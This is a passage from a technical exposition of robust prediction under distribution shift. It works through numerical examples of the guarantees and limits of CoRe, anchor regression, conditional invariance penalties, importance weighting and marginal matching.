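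Bai and colleagues bound the target risk for a finite penalty on squared logit differences when the pairs are noisy. In their model, noise adds a variance of σ² to the difference within a pair in every direction. Let g be the mean squared style difference within pairs in the least varied style direction, let ρ² bound the mean squared shift in the target in any style direction, and let w* be the best predictor that ignores style. With unlimited pairs, the part of the bound that depends on λ is

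(λσ²/2)‖w*‖² + ρ² / (8λ(g + σ²)).

As λ increases, the first term grows because the penalty also suppresses useful features, while the second shrinks because the predictor becomes less sensitive to style. Without noise, both terms vanish as λ → ∞, in line with Theorem 1. If σ = 0.1, g = 1, ‖w*‖ = 2 and ρ = 1, the best λ is about 2.5 and the sum of the terms is about 0.10. For ρ = 10, the best λ is about 25 and the sum is about 1.0, more than the total loss of 0.69 from always predicting 50%. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee against very large shifts, although an upper bound cannot show that CoRe fails in this case.

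### Style directions that the groups miss

If the style differences within groups do not span all q directions, an infinite penalty leaves some style directions unrestricted, and ordinary training will almost surely use them. This can happen even when variation within groups is large. Suppose brightness and contrast always change by the same amount within groups. The penalty then only requires their weights to sum to zero, so the weights could be 1 and −1. A new camera that raises brightness by 10 and leaves contrast unchanged would change every logit by 10.

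*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for methods that compare environments. If the average style is (0, 0) in one environment and (5, 5) in another, each feature differs by 5, but the difference between the two features is 0 in both environments. Their analysis therefore uses the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the differences between environments. In this example the eigenvalues are 50 and 0, and the zero shows that there is a direction in which the average style does not change.

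A1 and the definition of 𝓕_ξ both exclude such cases. If style has no variance in some direction within groups, the matrix Σ_{y,id} has no inverse, and a shift in that direction in effect counts as infinitely large, so it lies outside 𝓕_ξ for every ξ. "Arbitrarily strong" therefore means shifts of any size, but only of kinds that occur between training photos of the same person.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues shows that covering every direction matters in practice. In their training photos, both the background and a nearby object correlated with the type of car. They penalized logit differences within each of 256 pairs and measured accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object. This accuracy was 20.4% without any pairs, 42.6% when the pairs differed only in the object, 52.9% when they differed only in background, and 68.3% with half of each kind.

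### Changes in the mix of labels and people

D_style compares style distributions within each group and places no explicit limit on how common each group is. But the proof relies on the claim that, for θ in I, the loss is the same under every F in 𝓕_ξ as under F₀. An invariant predictor can have a higher loss for some people than for others, so its loss can change when the joint distribution of Y and ID changes. The theorem therefore needs the additional premise that this distribution stays fixed. The causal model is broader than this premise allows, since its first equation lets the environment change P(Y).

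The earlier toy example shows what can go wrong if the mix of people changes. The classes are balanced, the visibility of a frame matches the label for 80% of people, and we suppose that visibility is fixed for each person. The best invariant predictor gives a probability of glasses of 0.8 if a frame is visible and 0.2 if not. Its loss is 0.22 for typical people, 1.61 for atypical people and 0.50 on average. In an environment with only atypical people, its average loss would be 1.61. If 𝓕 allowed every possible mix of people, the best worst-case predictor would give everyone a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, and CoRe would not converge to it.

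A change in P(Y) alone can also invalidate the result. If only 10% of people in the training data wear glasses, the best invariant predictor (with an intercept) has an average loss of 0.25, but a loss of 1.67 among people with glasses. A predictor fitted to balanced classes would have a loss of 0.50 in each class, so its worst-case loss over all possible class proportions would be much lower.

Other work treats this premise explicitly. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers only environments with the same P(Y). *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) allows the distribution of the invariant features to change, and points out that the examples with the highest loss then determine the worst case.

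### Infinite loss and the error rate

The pooled estimator's loss is infinite only because the loss function and the logit are both unbounded. If the classifier limited its logits to between −5 and 5, its loss could not exceed log(1 + e⁵), about 5.0, however much it relied on style.

With the 0–1 loss, the worst-case risk is at most 1. A linear classifier with Wᵀθ ≠ 0 reaches this limit because the shift can depend on the label. The shift can lower the logits of all photos with label 1 and raise those of all the others until every prediction is wrong. Bai and colleagues prove a similar result for their model, where the error rate tends to 1 and the logistic risk to infinity even though the joint distribution of the stable features and labels stays the same. If the shift must be the same for every photo, as with a new camera, the classifier eventually assigns them all to one class as the shift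 grows. For balanced classes, its error rate is then 50%, but its logistic loss still grows without limit.

L_∞ also does not distinguish strong reliance on style from negligible reliance. With θ₂ = 1, a style shift of 2 changes the logit by 2, whereas with θ₂ = 0.001 the same change takes a shift of 2,000. Both predictors have L_∞ = ∞, so comparing them requires a limit on the size of the shift.

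CoRe's limiting predictor has the same error rate under every style shift, because its predictions do not change. But CoRe minimizes the logistic loss, and the invariant predictor with the lowest logistic loss does not always have the lowest error rate. The optimality in Theorem 1 therefore does not automatically extend to the 0–1 loss.

### When the best worst-case predictor is no better than chance

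CoRe can only use the part of the core signal that is perpendicular to the columns of W. In the earlier example of two equally brightened pixels, W = (1, 1)ᵀ and θ₂ = −θ₁, so the logit depends only on the difference between the pixels. This difference reveals glasses if they darken only the first pixel, but not if they darken both by the same amount. In the latter case, with balanced classes, the lowest possible L_∞ is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss from always predicting 50%. CoRe still converges to the best achievable worst-case loss, as the theorem states, but the resulting predictor is no better than chance.

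Invariance is optimal in Theorem 1 because unlimited shifts give any predictor that relies on style an infinite worst-case risk. It may not be optimal for other sets of distributions. Veitch and colleagues show that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not in general have the lowest worst-case risk over the environments they consider, and in one example it is a constant. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study variables given which the label's distribution is invariant. They give sufficient conditions for a predictor based on such variables to have the lowest worst-case risk among all predictors, linear or not, and show by examples that these conditions cannot in general be dropped.

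In the two-pixel example, suppose that glasses darken both pixels by 1, and that the brightness of photos otherwise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold halfway between the two class means is five standard deviations from each, so it misclassifies almost no photos in training. If brightness shifts by at most 0.2 in new environments, the threshold still misclassifies no more than about 0.13% of photos, while the predictor with the lowest L_∞ misclassifies half of them.

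## The guarantee under small shifts

A predictor that withstands unlimited style shifts can be needlessly inaccurate when shifts are small, as in the two-pixel example. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's second theorem approximates the worst-case loss L_ξ for a limited shift. It also lets one interpret the penalty weight λ as the size of the shift to guard against.

### Theorem 2

The theorem allows any number of classes and does not require style to affect the image linearly. It has two assumptions:

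- **B1.** If the style of every photo shifts by δ, the expected loss is a twice differentiable function of δ with a bounded and continuous second derivative.
- **B2.** Within each group, the variance of style is at most ζ in every direction.

Then

sup_{F ∈ 𝓕_ξ} E_F[ℓ(Y, f(X))] = E_{F₀}[ℓ(Y, f(X))] + √ξ · E[√Var(ℓ(Y, f(X)) | Y, ID)] + O(max{ξ, ζ}).

The middle term is CoRe's standard-deviation penalty on the loss, with weight λ = √ξ.

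Suppose the brightness of a person's photos has a standard deviation of 5, and the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit of brightness. The loss then has a standard deviation of 0.5 within groups. Making every photo brighter by 1 is a shift of size (1/5)² = 0.04, so guarding against it requires ξ = 0.04 and λ = 0.2. The predicted rise in loss is 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the rise from one unit of brightness.

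### The derivation

For one group, let L(s) be the loss on a photo with style s. Let g be the slope of L at the group's average style, Σ the covariance matrix of style, and Δ a random shift.

1. For a small shift, E[L(S + Δ)] ≈ E[L(S)] + E[gᵀΔ].
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀΔ ≤ √(gᵀΣg) · √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ). If the cost E[ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ] is at most ξ, the expected loss therefore rises by at most √ξ · √(gᵀΣg). The shift Δ = √ξ · Σg / √(gᵀΣg) attains this limit.
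3. Since L is nearly linear over a small range of styles, Var(L(S)) ≈ gᵀΣg. The largest rise is therefore about √ξ times the standard deviation of the loss.

Averaging over groups gives the penalty term. The learner never observes g or Σ, but the spread of the loss within a group reflects both. This is why the theorem needs a distance that measures shifts relative to natural variation. If the theorem limited the plain length of Δ instead, the largest rise would be √ξ · ‖g‖, which the learner could not calculate without knowing the style features.

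The third step applies the limit ξ to each group separately, but the definition of 𝓕_ξ limits only the average of D_{y,id} over groups. A shift can therefore concentrate on the groups where it does the most harm, and the first-order rise becomes √ξ · √E[Var(ℓ | Y, ID)], which is never smaller than the theorem's. If two equally common groups have losses with standard deviations of 0 and 1, the theorem's penalty is 0.5 and the corrected penalty is 0.71. For ξ = 0.04, the predicted rise is 0.14 instead of 0.1. The theorem's formula is correct if D_{y,id} ≤ ξ in every group.

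### The size of the remainder

The stated remainder is too large for the theorem to be informative. If the loss has a bounded slope, its standard deviation within groups is at most of order √ζ, so the penalty term is at most of order √(ξζ). This is the geometric mean of ξ and ζ, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The formula would therefore still be true if the penalty were doubled or removed. The preprint and the journal version both give the remainder in this form.

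A more careful calculation fixes most of the problem. Style variance is at most ζ in every direction, so a shift with cost ξ has average squared length at most ξζ, and the second-order term omitted in step 1 is of order ξζ. Treating the slope as constant within a group and replacing the variance of the loss by gᵀΣg each add an error of order √ξ · ζ. These error bounds require the loss itself, not just its average, to be smooth in style, and the fourth moments of style to be of order ζ². The remainder is then O(√ξ · ζ + ξζ), which is small compared with √(ξζ) if both ζ and ξζ are small.

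A small ξ does not by itself make the prediction accurate. Suppose that a group's style is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance ζ, and that the loss is ks²/2 plus a constant, so its slope is zero at the average style. The standard deviation of the loss is then kζ/√2, and the predicted rise is about 0.71 · √ξ · kζ. But increasing every style value's distance from the mean by a fraction √ξ is also a shift of size ξ, and it raises the loss by (√ξ + ξ/2) · kζ. For ξ = 0.04, the actual rise is 0.22kζ, against a prediction of 0.14kζ. As ξ shrinks, the ratio of actual to predicted rise falls only to √2. Such errors matter little if most groups have a clear slope and ζ is small relative to the curvature of the loss. The comparison with curvature is needed because the units of style are arbitrary.

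Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen warn that higher-order terms could dominate under larger shifts. The first-order approximation can then fail badly for a confident classifier. Suppose a photo with glasses has a logit of 6, and one standard deviation of style changes the logit by 1. The logistic loss is 0.0025, and its slope has about the same magnitude. For a shift of 10 standard deviations, the first-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.025. But the logit can fall to −4, which raises the loss by 4.0.

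### Choosing λ

The best predictor depends on the expected shift. Suppose predictor A has a training loss of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, while B has a training loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the training loss plus λ times the penalty is 0.30 for A and 0.31 for B, so A is slightly better. At λ = 0.2, the totals are 0.35 and 0.32, so B is better. They are equal at λ = 0.125, which corresponds to a shift of an eighth of a standard deviation.

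Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call the choice of λ somewhat subjective. Their rule based on held-out loss limits the accuracy lost if nothing changes, and the resulting λ determines the size of shift covered. Choosing ξ directly is hard because the squared sizes of separate shifts add up, and the number of style features in an image is usually unknown. If 100 uncorrelated style features each shift by 0.2 standard deviations, the total is 4 and λ should be 2.

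The equation λ = √ξ also applies only to the true penalty on the standard deviation of the loss, so it can't convert values of λ for the variance of the logit into shift sizes. The estimated penalty is often too small, because groups with a single photo contribute zeros. For groups of two photos, the estimated standard deviation averages 56% of the true one if losses are normally distributed.

Theorem 2 covers only the case of unlimited data. Showing that training on a growing sample minimizes the same quantity would require the average loss and the estimated penalty to converge to their true values uniformly over all predictors. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen consider this reasonable in general, but whether it holds depends on the class of predictors and on how one estimates the variance.

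### Balls around the training distribution

Other robust methods protect against different sets of distributions. Distance-based distributionally robust optimization uses a ball of all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. This distance is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new density to the old, or a Wasserstein distance like the one in D_style but computed on the whole input. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for linear models that instead uses a variable recorded in training, such as the time or place of measurement, to determine which shifts are plausible.

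| Method | Shifts covered | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | Changes in how common different training examples are | A radius |
| Wasserstein ball | Small changes to any part of the input | A radius and a distance between inputs |
| CoRe | Style changes of the kinds that occur within groups | A shift size and some IDs |
| Anchor regression | Shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data | A shift size, the anchor and a linear model |

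A KL ball cannot contain inputs that never occur in training, such as photos from a much darker camera. It also does not distinguish core from style. In the toy glasses example, the test distribution has a KL divergence of 0.8 · log 9 ≈ 1.76 from the training distribution. A ball of that radius also contains the distribution made up only of the 20% of training photos in which the frame feature C contradicts the label, since its divergence is log 5 ≈ 1.61. Over this ball, the worst-case error is 100% for predicting from C but 90% for predicting from image quality S. With the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error over any KL ball depends only on the training error and never falls as that error rises, so minimising it never favours a classifier with a higher training error.

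A Wasserstein ball can contain new inputs, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen consider it suitable for adversarial examples. But erasing a thin frame may change only a few pixels, while brighter light changes all of them. With an ordinary pixel distance, a ball large enough to include the lighting change may also include photos with the evidence for the label erased. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a simple linear case in which treating all inputs alike leads to a ridge penalty. If every input in the new data has additional independent measurement error with variance up to γ, the worst-case squared error of the coefficients b is the training error plus γ Σ b_k².

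### Anchor regression

An anchor A is a variable that no other variable in the model influences. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the inputs X, a numerical label Y and hidden variables H satisfy

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA,

where B and M are fixed matrices and ε is noise independent of A. In a new environment, some shift v takes the place of MA. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimize

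E[(r − E[r|A])²] + γ · E[E[r|A]²], where r = Y − Xᵀb.

If A records the environment, the first term is the variance of the prediction error within environments, and the second is each environment's mean error, squared and then averaged across environments.

For every b, this sum equals the largest mean squared error over the shifts v that satisfy (wᵀv)² ≤ γ · E[(wᵀMA)²] for every vector w. The prediction error, r = wᵀ(ε + v), is linear in the noise and the shift, for some w that depends on b. Its mean square is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)², and the largest possible value of (wᵀv)² is γ times its training average, E[(wᵀMA)²]. The equality is exact because the square of a linear function has no terms beyond second order.

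In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Anchor regression gives b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ), and if X shifts by t in a new environment, the mean squared errors are:

| Shift t | γ = 0 (b = 2) | γ = 1, least squares (b = 1.67) | γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | γ → ∞, causal (b = 1) |
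|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | 8.00 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 28.00 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the worst error for shifts up to √5 is 4.43, the lowest of any coefficient. The causal coefficient is better only for shifts beyond about 3.5. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) describes this as a common drawback of causal models, which withstand arbitrarily strong shifts but often predict poorly under bounded ones.

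Anchors may also act on Y or on hidden variables, so the method can cover shifts that CoRe's model of style excludes. Bühlmann suggests choosing γ by deciding in advance how strong a shift to expect, by leaving out whole environments and minimizing the worst error on them, or by choosing a quantile of the expected squared error given A to minimize. If all variables are jointly normal, minimizing the 95% quantile corresponds to γ ≈ 3.84, the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

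### Bounded shifts in new directions

Neither CoRe nor anchor regression protects against shifts in directions that did not vary in training. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) calculates how well any method can do if such shifts are also bounded. In its linear model, Y depends on X through causal coefficients β*, and training data determine β* only in the directions in which the environments shifted X. The paper therefore considers the worst case over all β* that fit the training data and do not exceed a maximum length.

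Let C be the largest possible length of the undetermined part of β*, and b_new the predictor's weights in the new directions. A shift of squared size up to γ′ in those directions adds γ′(C + ‖b_new‖)² to the worst-case error. If C = 1, ‖b_new‖ = 0.5 and γ′ = 4, the added error is 9, compared with 4 for a predictor that ignores the new directions. Once γ′ passes a threshold, ignoring them is optimal. Anchor regression generally gives them some weight, whatever its γ, so it is close to optimal only when the new shifts are small. Even the best possible worst-case error grows in proportion to γ′, because the shifted inputs may affect Y in an unknown way. In the CoRe model, style features have no effect on the label, so a predictor that ignored an unseen style direction would avoid this added error.

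Kostin and colleagues also tested these methods on gene-expression data. In each of 28 tasks, they predicted one gene's activity from three others, training on ordinary cells and cells in which one of the three was switched off. Anchor regression did best when the test data contained only the intervention seen in training, but it fell further behind a method that allows for unseen directions as the share of test data from other interventions grew.

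A few labelled target examples can help decide whether a shift is large enough to justify an invariant predictor. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this choice for linear regression when the label's distribution may be invariant given each candidate feature set. If two candidates differ in target risk by Δ, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better one with far fewer than 1/Δ labelled target examples. Up to constant factors, a difference of 0.01 requires 100 examples and 0.1 requires 10. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between candidates, so knowing about invariance is most useful when shifts are large.

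## From a few observed environments and finite data to a new environment

CIP assumes that features conditionally invariant across the sources remain so in the target. Wu and colleagues describe this assumption as a hope, and it cannot be tested with labelled source data.

Generalizing from the source environments to a new one fails if something shifts in the new environment that did not shift across the sources. Suppose that Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that two medical measurements X₁ and X₂ each equal Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The source hospitals all use the same machine for X₂ but different machines for X₁, each of which adds its own constant to the readings. Only X₂ is conditionally invariant across the sources, so CIP predicts the sign of X₂, which is wrong for 2.3% of patients in every source. A new hospital then uses a machine that adds 2 to X₂. The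 average reading in class −1 rises from −1 to 1, and the rule now misclassifies 97.7% of that class and about 49% of all patients. Data from more source hospitals would not have revealed the problem if they all used the same machine for X₂.

### Shifted means in linear models

Chen and Bühlmann work out what the step requires in a linear model. In the anticausal version, a numerical label Y and the inputs X satisfy

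Y = a_Y + ε_Y and X = BX + bY + a_X + ε_X,

where B and b are fixed and the noise has the same distribution everywhere. Environments differ only in the shifts a_X and a_Y. The guarantee for CIP has two conditions on a_X, measured as a difference from the first source. The source shifts must leave at least one direction unshifted, so that an invariant feature exists, and the target shift must be a linear combination of the source shifts. The hospital example violates the second condition. Adding sources makes the second condition more plausible, but it can also leave fewer invariant directions.

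Marginal matching does not need the second condition, because it uses unlabelled inputs from the target. Chen and Bühlmann study a simple version with one source. It minimizes the source error among linear predictors whose average prediction is the same in source and target. If the new hospital's machine for X₁ is the same as the source's, this method drops X₂ and predicts from X₁.

Whether marginal matching helps depends on the causal direction and on whether Y itself shifts. Chen and Bühlmann calculate the mean squared error in the target for three small examples:

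| Example | Best linear predictor for the target | Regression on the source | Marginal matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs cause Y | 0.200 | 0.200 | 16.333 |
| Y causes inputs | 0.040 | 2.600 | 0.086 |
| Y causes inputs and also shifts | 0.040 | 0.200 | 4.066 |

In the first example, Y is the sum of two inputs plus noise. The inputs are lower in the target, so the average of Y falls from 2 to −2. Marginal matching keeps the average prediction at 2, which is 4 too high and adds 16 to the squared error.

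In the second example, two inputs are effects of Y and a third is unrelated to it. All three are lower by 2 in the target, although Y has not changed. Ordinary regression predicts too low a Y because the inputs are lower. Marginal matching gives the two effects weights of 2/7 each and the third input a weight of −4/7, so the shifts cancel. The third input helps because it reveals the shift.

In the third example, the average of Y falls from 1 in the source to −1 in the target. One of Y's two effects normally rises when Y falls, but a direct downward shift in that effect exactly cancels the rise. The effect's average is therefore the same in both environments, so marginal matching uses only that effect to predict Y. The predictions are 2 too high on average, which adds 4 to the squared error.

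If the mean of Y shifts by δ in the anticausal model, the error of marginal matching includes δ². If Y does not shift, the method discards only the one direction in which source and target differ. Its target error then equals its source error, so a learner with several sources can apply the method to each and keep the version with the lowest source error. Matching averages does not help if the environments differ only in the variance of the inputs, because the averages then match for every predictor.

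CIP discards every direction in which the sources differ, up to M − 1 directions for M sources. It therefore tends to predict less well than marginal matching when Y does not shift, but it is much less sensitive to a shift in Y. Chen and Bühlmann combine the two methods in conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), which uses CIP's prediction as a stand-in for Y, subtracts the part of the change in the inputs that a shift in Y would explain, and applies marginal matching to the rest.

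For example, suppose that ten inputs each equal Y plus independent noise, and that Y and the noise terms all have variance 1. The sources shift four of the inputs but not Y, and the target adds 20 to one of those four compared with the source used for matching. The mean squared errors in the target are:

| Method | Mean of Y unchanged | Mean of Y higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on one source | 3.40 | 3.07 |
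| Marginal matching | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| CIP | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| CIRM | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Best linear predictor for the target | 0.09 | 0.09 |

CIP uses the six inputs that no source shifted, each with a weight of 1/7. When Y rises by 1, CIP's average prediction rises by only 6/7, which explains the small increase in its error.

Without an invariant feature, unlabelled data cannot separate a shift in Y from a direct shift in the inputs. Chen and Bühlmann consider a single input that equals 2Y plus noise and whose average rises from 0 to 3. Y may have risen by 1.5, the input may have shifted directly by 3, or both may have shifted by 1. Each explanation leads to different predictions. Chen and Bühlmann also show by example that if some inputs are causes of Y and others are effects, marginal matching, CIP and CIRM can all do worse than a predictor based on the causes alone.

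### Estimating the new class proportions

In classification, a shift in Y means a change in the class proportions. Earlier methods of correcting for it assume that P(X|Y) stays the same. Wu and colleagues need only a classifier h that uses conditionally invariant features, so the rest of the input may change. For source m, let

- w_j = P_T(Y=j) / P_m(Y=j) be the unknown weight of class j,
- C_ij = P_m(h(X)=i, Y=j) be the share of source examples that have label j and receive the prediction i, and
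- μ_i = P_T(h(X)=i) be the share of target examples that receive the prediction i.

Conditional invariance implies that P(h(X)=i | Y=j) is the same in the source and target environments. Multiplying this probability by P_T(Y=j) and summing over j gives μ = Cw. The learner can estimate μ and C without target labels and, if C is invertible, solve for w.

Suppose that half of the source examples belong to each class, and that h recognizes 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 2. In the target, it assigns 34% of examples to class 1. The equations are

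0.45w₁ + 0.10w₂ = 0.34
0.05w₁ + 0.40w₂ = 0.66,

with the solution w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 1.6. Class 1 therefore makes up 0.5 · 0.4 = 20% of the target.

The importance-weighted version of CIP (IW-CIP) first fits an ordinary CIP classifier and uses it to estimate w for each source. It then trains a new classifier with the same invariance penalty, weighting each source example by ŵ for its class. Wu and colleagues see no clear benefit in repeating the procedure. Because the penalty is the same, there is no reason to expect the new classifier's features to be more invariant. The new classifier may also be less accurate on the sources, which would make the equations harder to solve reliably.

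Small departures from invariance distort the weights. If h misclassifies 25% of class 2 in the target instead of 20%, it assigns 38% of target examples to class 1 instead of 34%. The estimated share of class 1 is then 25.7% instead of 20%. With two classes, the error in the estimated share is the error in μ₁ divided by the difference between the rates at which h predicts class 1 in the two classes, which here is 0.04/0.7, or 5.7 percentage points. For a poor classifier that predicts class 1 for 55% of class 1 and 45% of class 2, the same error in μ₁ would shift the estimate by 40 percentage points.

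Wu and colleagues prove a general bound on the error in w. The bound grows with the departure from invariance and with the condition number of C, which measures how strongly errors in μ can affect the solution. It also has sampling terms that shrink as one over the square root of the number of source or target examples. More data therefore reduce the sampling error, but not the error from features that are no longer invariant.

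### A bound on the target risk

To measure the departure from invariance, let Ψ be the largest change between any source and the target in P(g(φ(X)) = i | Y = j), over all labels i and j and all classifiers g under consideration. If φ(X) is conditionally invariant, Ψ is 0. Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier h = g∘φ satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ Rₘ(h; ŵₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ max_j |wₘⱼ − ŵₘⱼ| + Ψ.

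The terms on the right are the reweighted source risk, the error in the class weights and the deviation from conditional invariance. In Rₘ(h; ŵₘ), each error on an example of class j has weight ŵₘⱼ.

The proof has two steps. First, with the correct weights, the reweighted source risk and the target risk are both averages of the error rates within classes, using the same class proportions. Those error rates differ by at most Ψ between a source and the target, so the two risks do too. Second, replacing the correct weights with the estimated ones changes the reweighted risk by at most the largest error in the weights.

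In the example where h misclassifies 25% of class 2 in the target, suppose all sources are alike and Ψ is 0.05. The estimated weights are then 0.514 and 1.486, while the true weights are 0.4 and 1.6.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Reweighted source risk | 17.4% |
| Error in the class weights | 11.4% |
| Deviation from conditional invariance | 5.0% |
| Upper bound on the target risk | 33.9% |
| Actual target risk | 22.0% |

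Most of the gap between the bound and the actual risk comes from the second term, which allows for an error on every source example. But the weights matter only for the examples that h misclassifies, which make up 15% of the source. Multiplying the second term by this error rate reduces it to 1.7% and the bound to 24.1%.

The learner can estimate only the first term, because the true weights and Ψ depend on the target labels. The bound therefore does not certify a particular classifier, but it shows which quantities have to be small, and IW-CIP tries to keep each of them small.

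A second theorem compares IW-CIP, trained on finite data, with the best classifier built on conditionally invariant features. With high probability, its target risk exceeds that classifier's by at most the sum of four terms:

- the invariance penalty that the best invariant features incur on finite source data,
- twice the average error in the class weights,
- the value of Ψ for the features that IW-CIP has learned, and
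- a sampling term that depends on the complexity of the classifiers and features.

The first and last terms vanish as the source samples grow. In the theorem, each of the three steps of IW-CIP uses a separate part of the source data. Ψ may not be small even with unlimited data from each source, because it also depends on how the target differs from the sources.

### How many sources are enough

Wu and colleagues bound Ψ in a model where the inputs have normally distributed noise and environments shift the mean of each class. The mean of class y can move in d directions. Let v_m be its shift in source m, measured from the first source, and v_T its shift in the target. The bound requires a number ζ such that, in every direction u and for every source m,

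[uᵀ(v_T − v_m)]² ≤ ζ · average of (uᵀv_k)² over the sources k = 2, …, M.

A large ζ means the target has moved much further than the sources in some direction. In the hospital example, no ζ satisfies the condition, because for the direction of X₂ the left side is 4 and the right side is zero.

For linear features, Wu and colleagues prove that Ψ² ≤ 2ζΠ, where ζΠ is taken from the class in which it is largest. For a single feature, Π is the average squared difference between its class mean in the first source and its class means in the others, divided by its variance within the class. CIP can reduce Π but not ζ. Suppose the remaining differences between sources are about 0.05 standard deviations, so Π = 0.0025. If ζ = 4, then Ψ is at most 0.14. If ζ = 400, the bound is 1.4, which is useless because Ψ cannot exceed 1. A small difference between sources can therefore matter if the target shift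 is much larger than the source shifts.

M sources provide M − 1 shifts relative to the first, and these span at most M − 1 directions. Covering d directions therefore takes at least d + 1 sources, however many examples each source contains. The 2018 tests on PACS had three sources, which could have revealed at most two directions per class in this model. These are independent directions of change, so a change in lighting may alter every pixel and still count as one direction.

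Even d + 1 sources may barely vary in some directions. Wu and colleagues therefore consider source and target shifts that are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with equal variance in all directions. For L classes, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ 1 + r(√d + √(2 log(2L/δ)))²

for some constant r > 1, with a value of ζ that depends on r. For two classes and a probability of 95%, this means at least 39 sources for 10 directions and 169 for 100 directions. As d increases, the required number grows roughly in proportion to it.

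With these numbers of sources, ζ is of order d + log M, so Π must be much smaller than 1/d for Ψ to be small. The result also assumes that the target is a typical draw from the distribution that produced the sources. This assumption fails if the target hospital has a type of machine that no source hospital could have had.

### The cost of discarding features that vary

A conditionally invariant classifier ignores some information about the label, so it may do worse than the best classifier for the target. Wu and colleagues show that this cost can be very small when many invariant features remain. Their example has two equally common classes and p inputs with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. Before any shift, the class means are ξσ and −ξσ in every input. Environments shift d of the inputs, and the other p − d are conditionally invariant. With high probability over the target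 shifts, the difference in target risk between the best invariant linear classifier and the best linear classifier for the target is at most a constant times

(√d + √log(1/δ)) · exp(−ξ²(p − d)/8).

The difference in risk declines exponentially because it cannot exceed the invariant classifier's error rate, which in this model is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ξ√(p − d). For ξ = 0.5, this error rate is 15.9% with 4 invariant inputs, 2.3% with 16 and 0.13% with 36. As p grows, the difference vanishes even if environments shift a fixed fraction of the inputs, as long as that fraction is below 1.

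This requires each invariant input to add independent evidence of similar strength. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so thousands of invariant pixels may be worth only a few independent inputs. The result also compares the two classifiers with unlimited data and does not account for the difficulty of finding the invariant inputs. The decline is slower in the regression model of Chen and Bühlmann. If k unshifted inputs each equal Y plus independent noise, all variances are 1, and the mean of Y does not change, a regression on those inputs has error 1/(1 + k).

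### Detecting failure without target labels

Marginal matching often predicts better than CIP, but it can also select label-flipping features without any sign of this in the source data. Wu and colleagues use an invariant classifier, h_inv, to detect such failures. If the class proportions are the same in source and target, h_inv has the same error rate in both, and the learner can estimate that rate from labelled source data. If another classifier h agrees with h_inv in the source but often disagrees with it in the target, h has probably failed.

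Let D_S and D_T be the shares of source and target examples on which the two classifiers disagree. Wu and colleagues prove that

R_T(h) ≥ R_S(h) − 2R_S(h_inv) + D_T − D_S.

If h has a source error of 2%, h_inv has a source error of 10%, and the disagreement rises from 10% to 60%, the target error of h is at least 2% − 20% + 60% − 10% = 32%.

A simpler argument gives a stronger result. Whenever the two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. They disagree on 60% of target examples, and h_inv is wrong on only 10%, so h must be wrong on at least 50%. In general,

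R_T(h) ≥ D_T − R_S(h_inv).

This triangle inequality is never weaker than the bound of Wu and colleagues, because R_S(h) cannot exceed R_S(h_inv) + D_S. It also does not require the source error of h. The same reasoning shows that the target error of h is at most D_T + R_S(h_inv), so in the example it is between 50% and 70%.

Both bounds depend on h_inv being invariant in the target. If it is only approximately invariant, its target error can exceed its source error by up to Ψ, and the lower limit falls by the same amount. With Ψ = 0.1, the limit in the example would be 40%. In the hospital example, CIP's own classifier fails, and this test could wrongly flag a classifier that correctly relied on X₁. A large rise in disagreement shows that at least one of the two classifiers has become unreliable, and the assumption that h_inv is invariant is the reason to suspect the other one.

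The test is weak if h_inv has a high error rate, so Wu and colleagues also apply it to a subset A of inputs on which h_inv is more accurate. This version can fail if A depends on features that are not invariant, although they state it for any subset. In the toy glasses example, let h_inv predict from the visible frame C, and let A contain the photos in which C and the image-quality feature S agree. The error rate of h_inv on these photos is 3% in training and 69% at test, although C is conditionally invariant and the class proportions do not change. With h = h_inv, their inequality would limit the difference between these error rates to about 5 percentage points. The result is correct if A depends only on the invariant features. The subset that Wu and colleagues suggest, the inputs for which the highest probability predicted by h_inv is large, meets this condition.

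### Matching with an invariant feature as a guide

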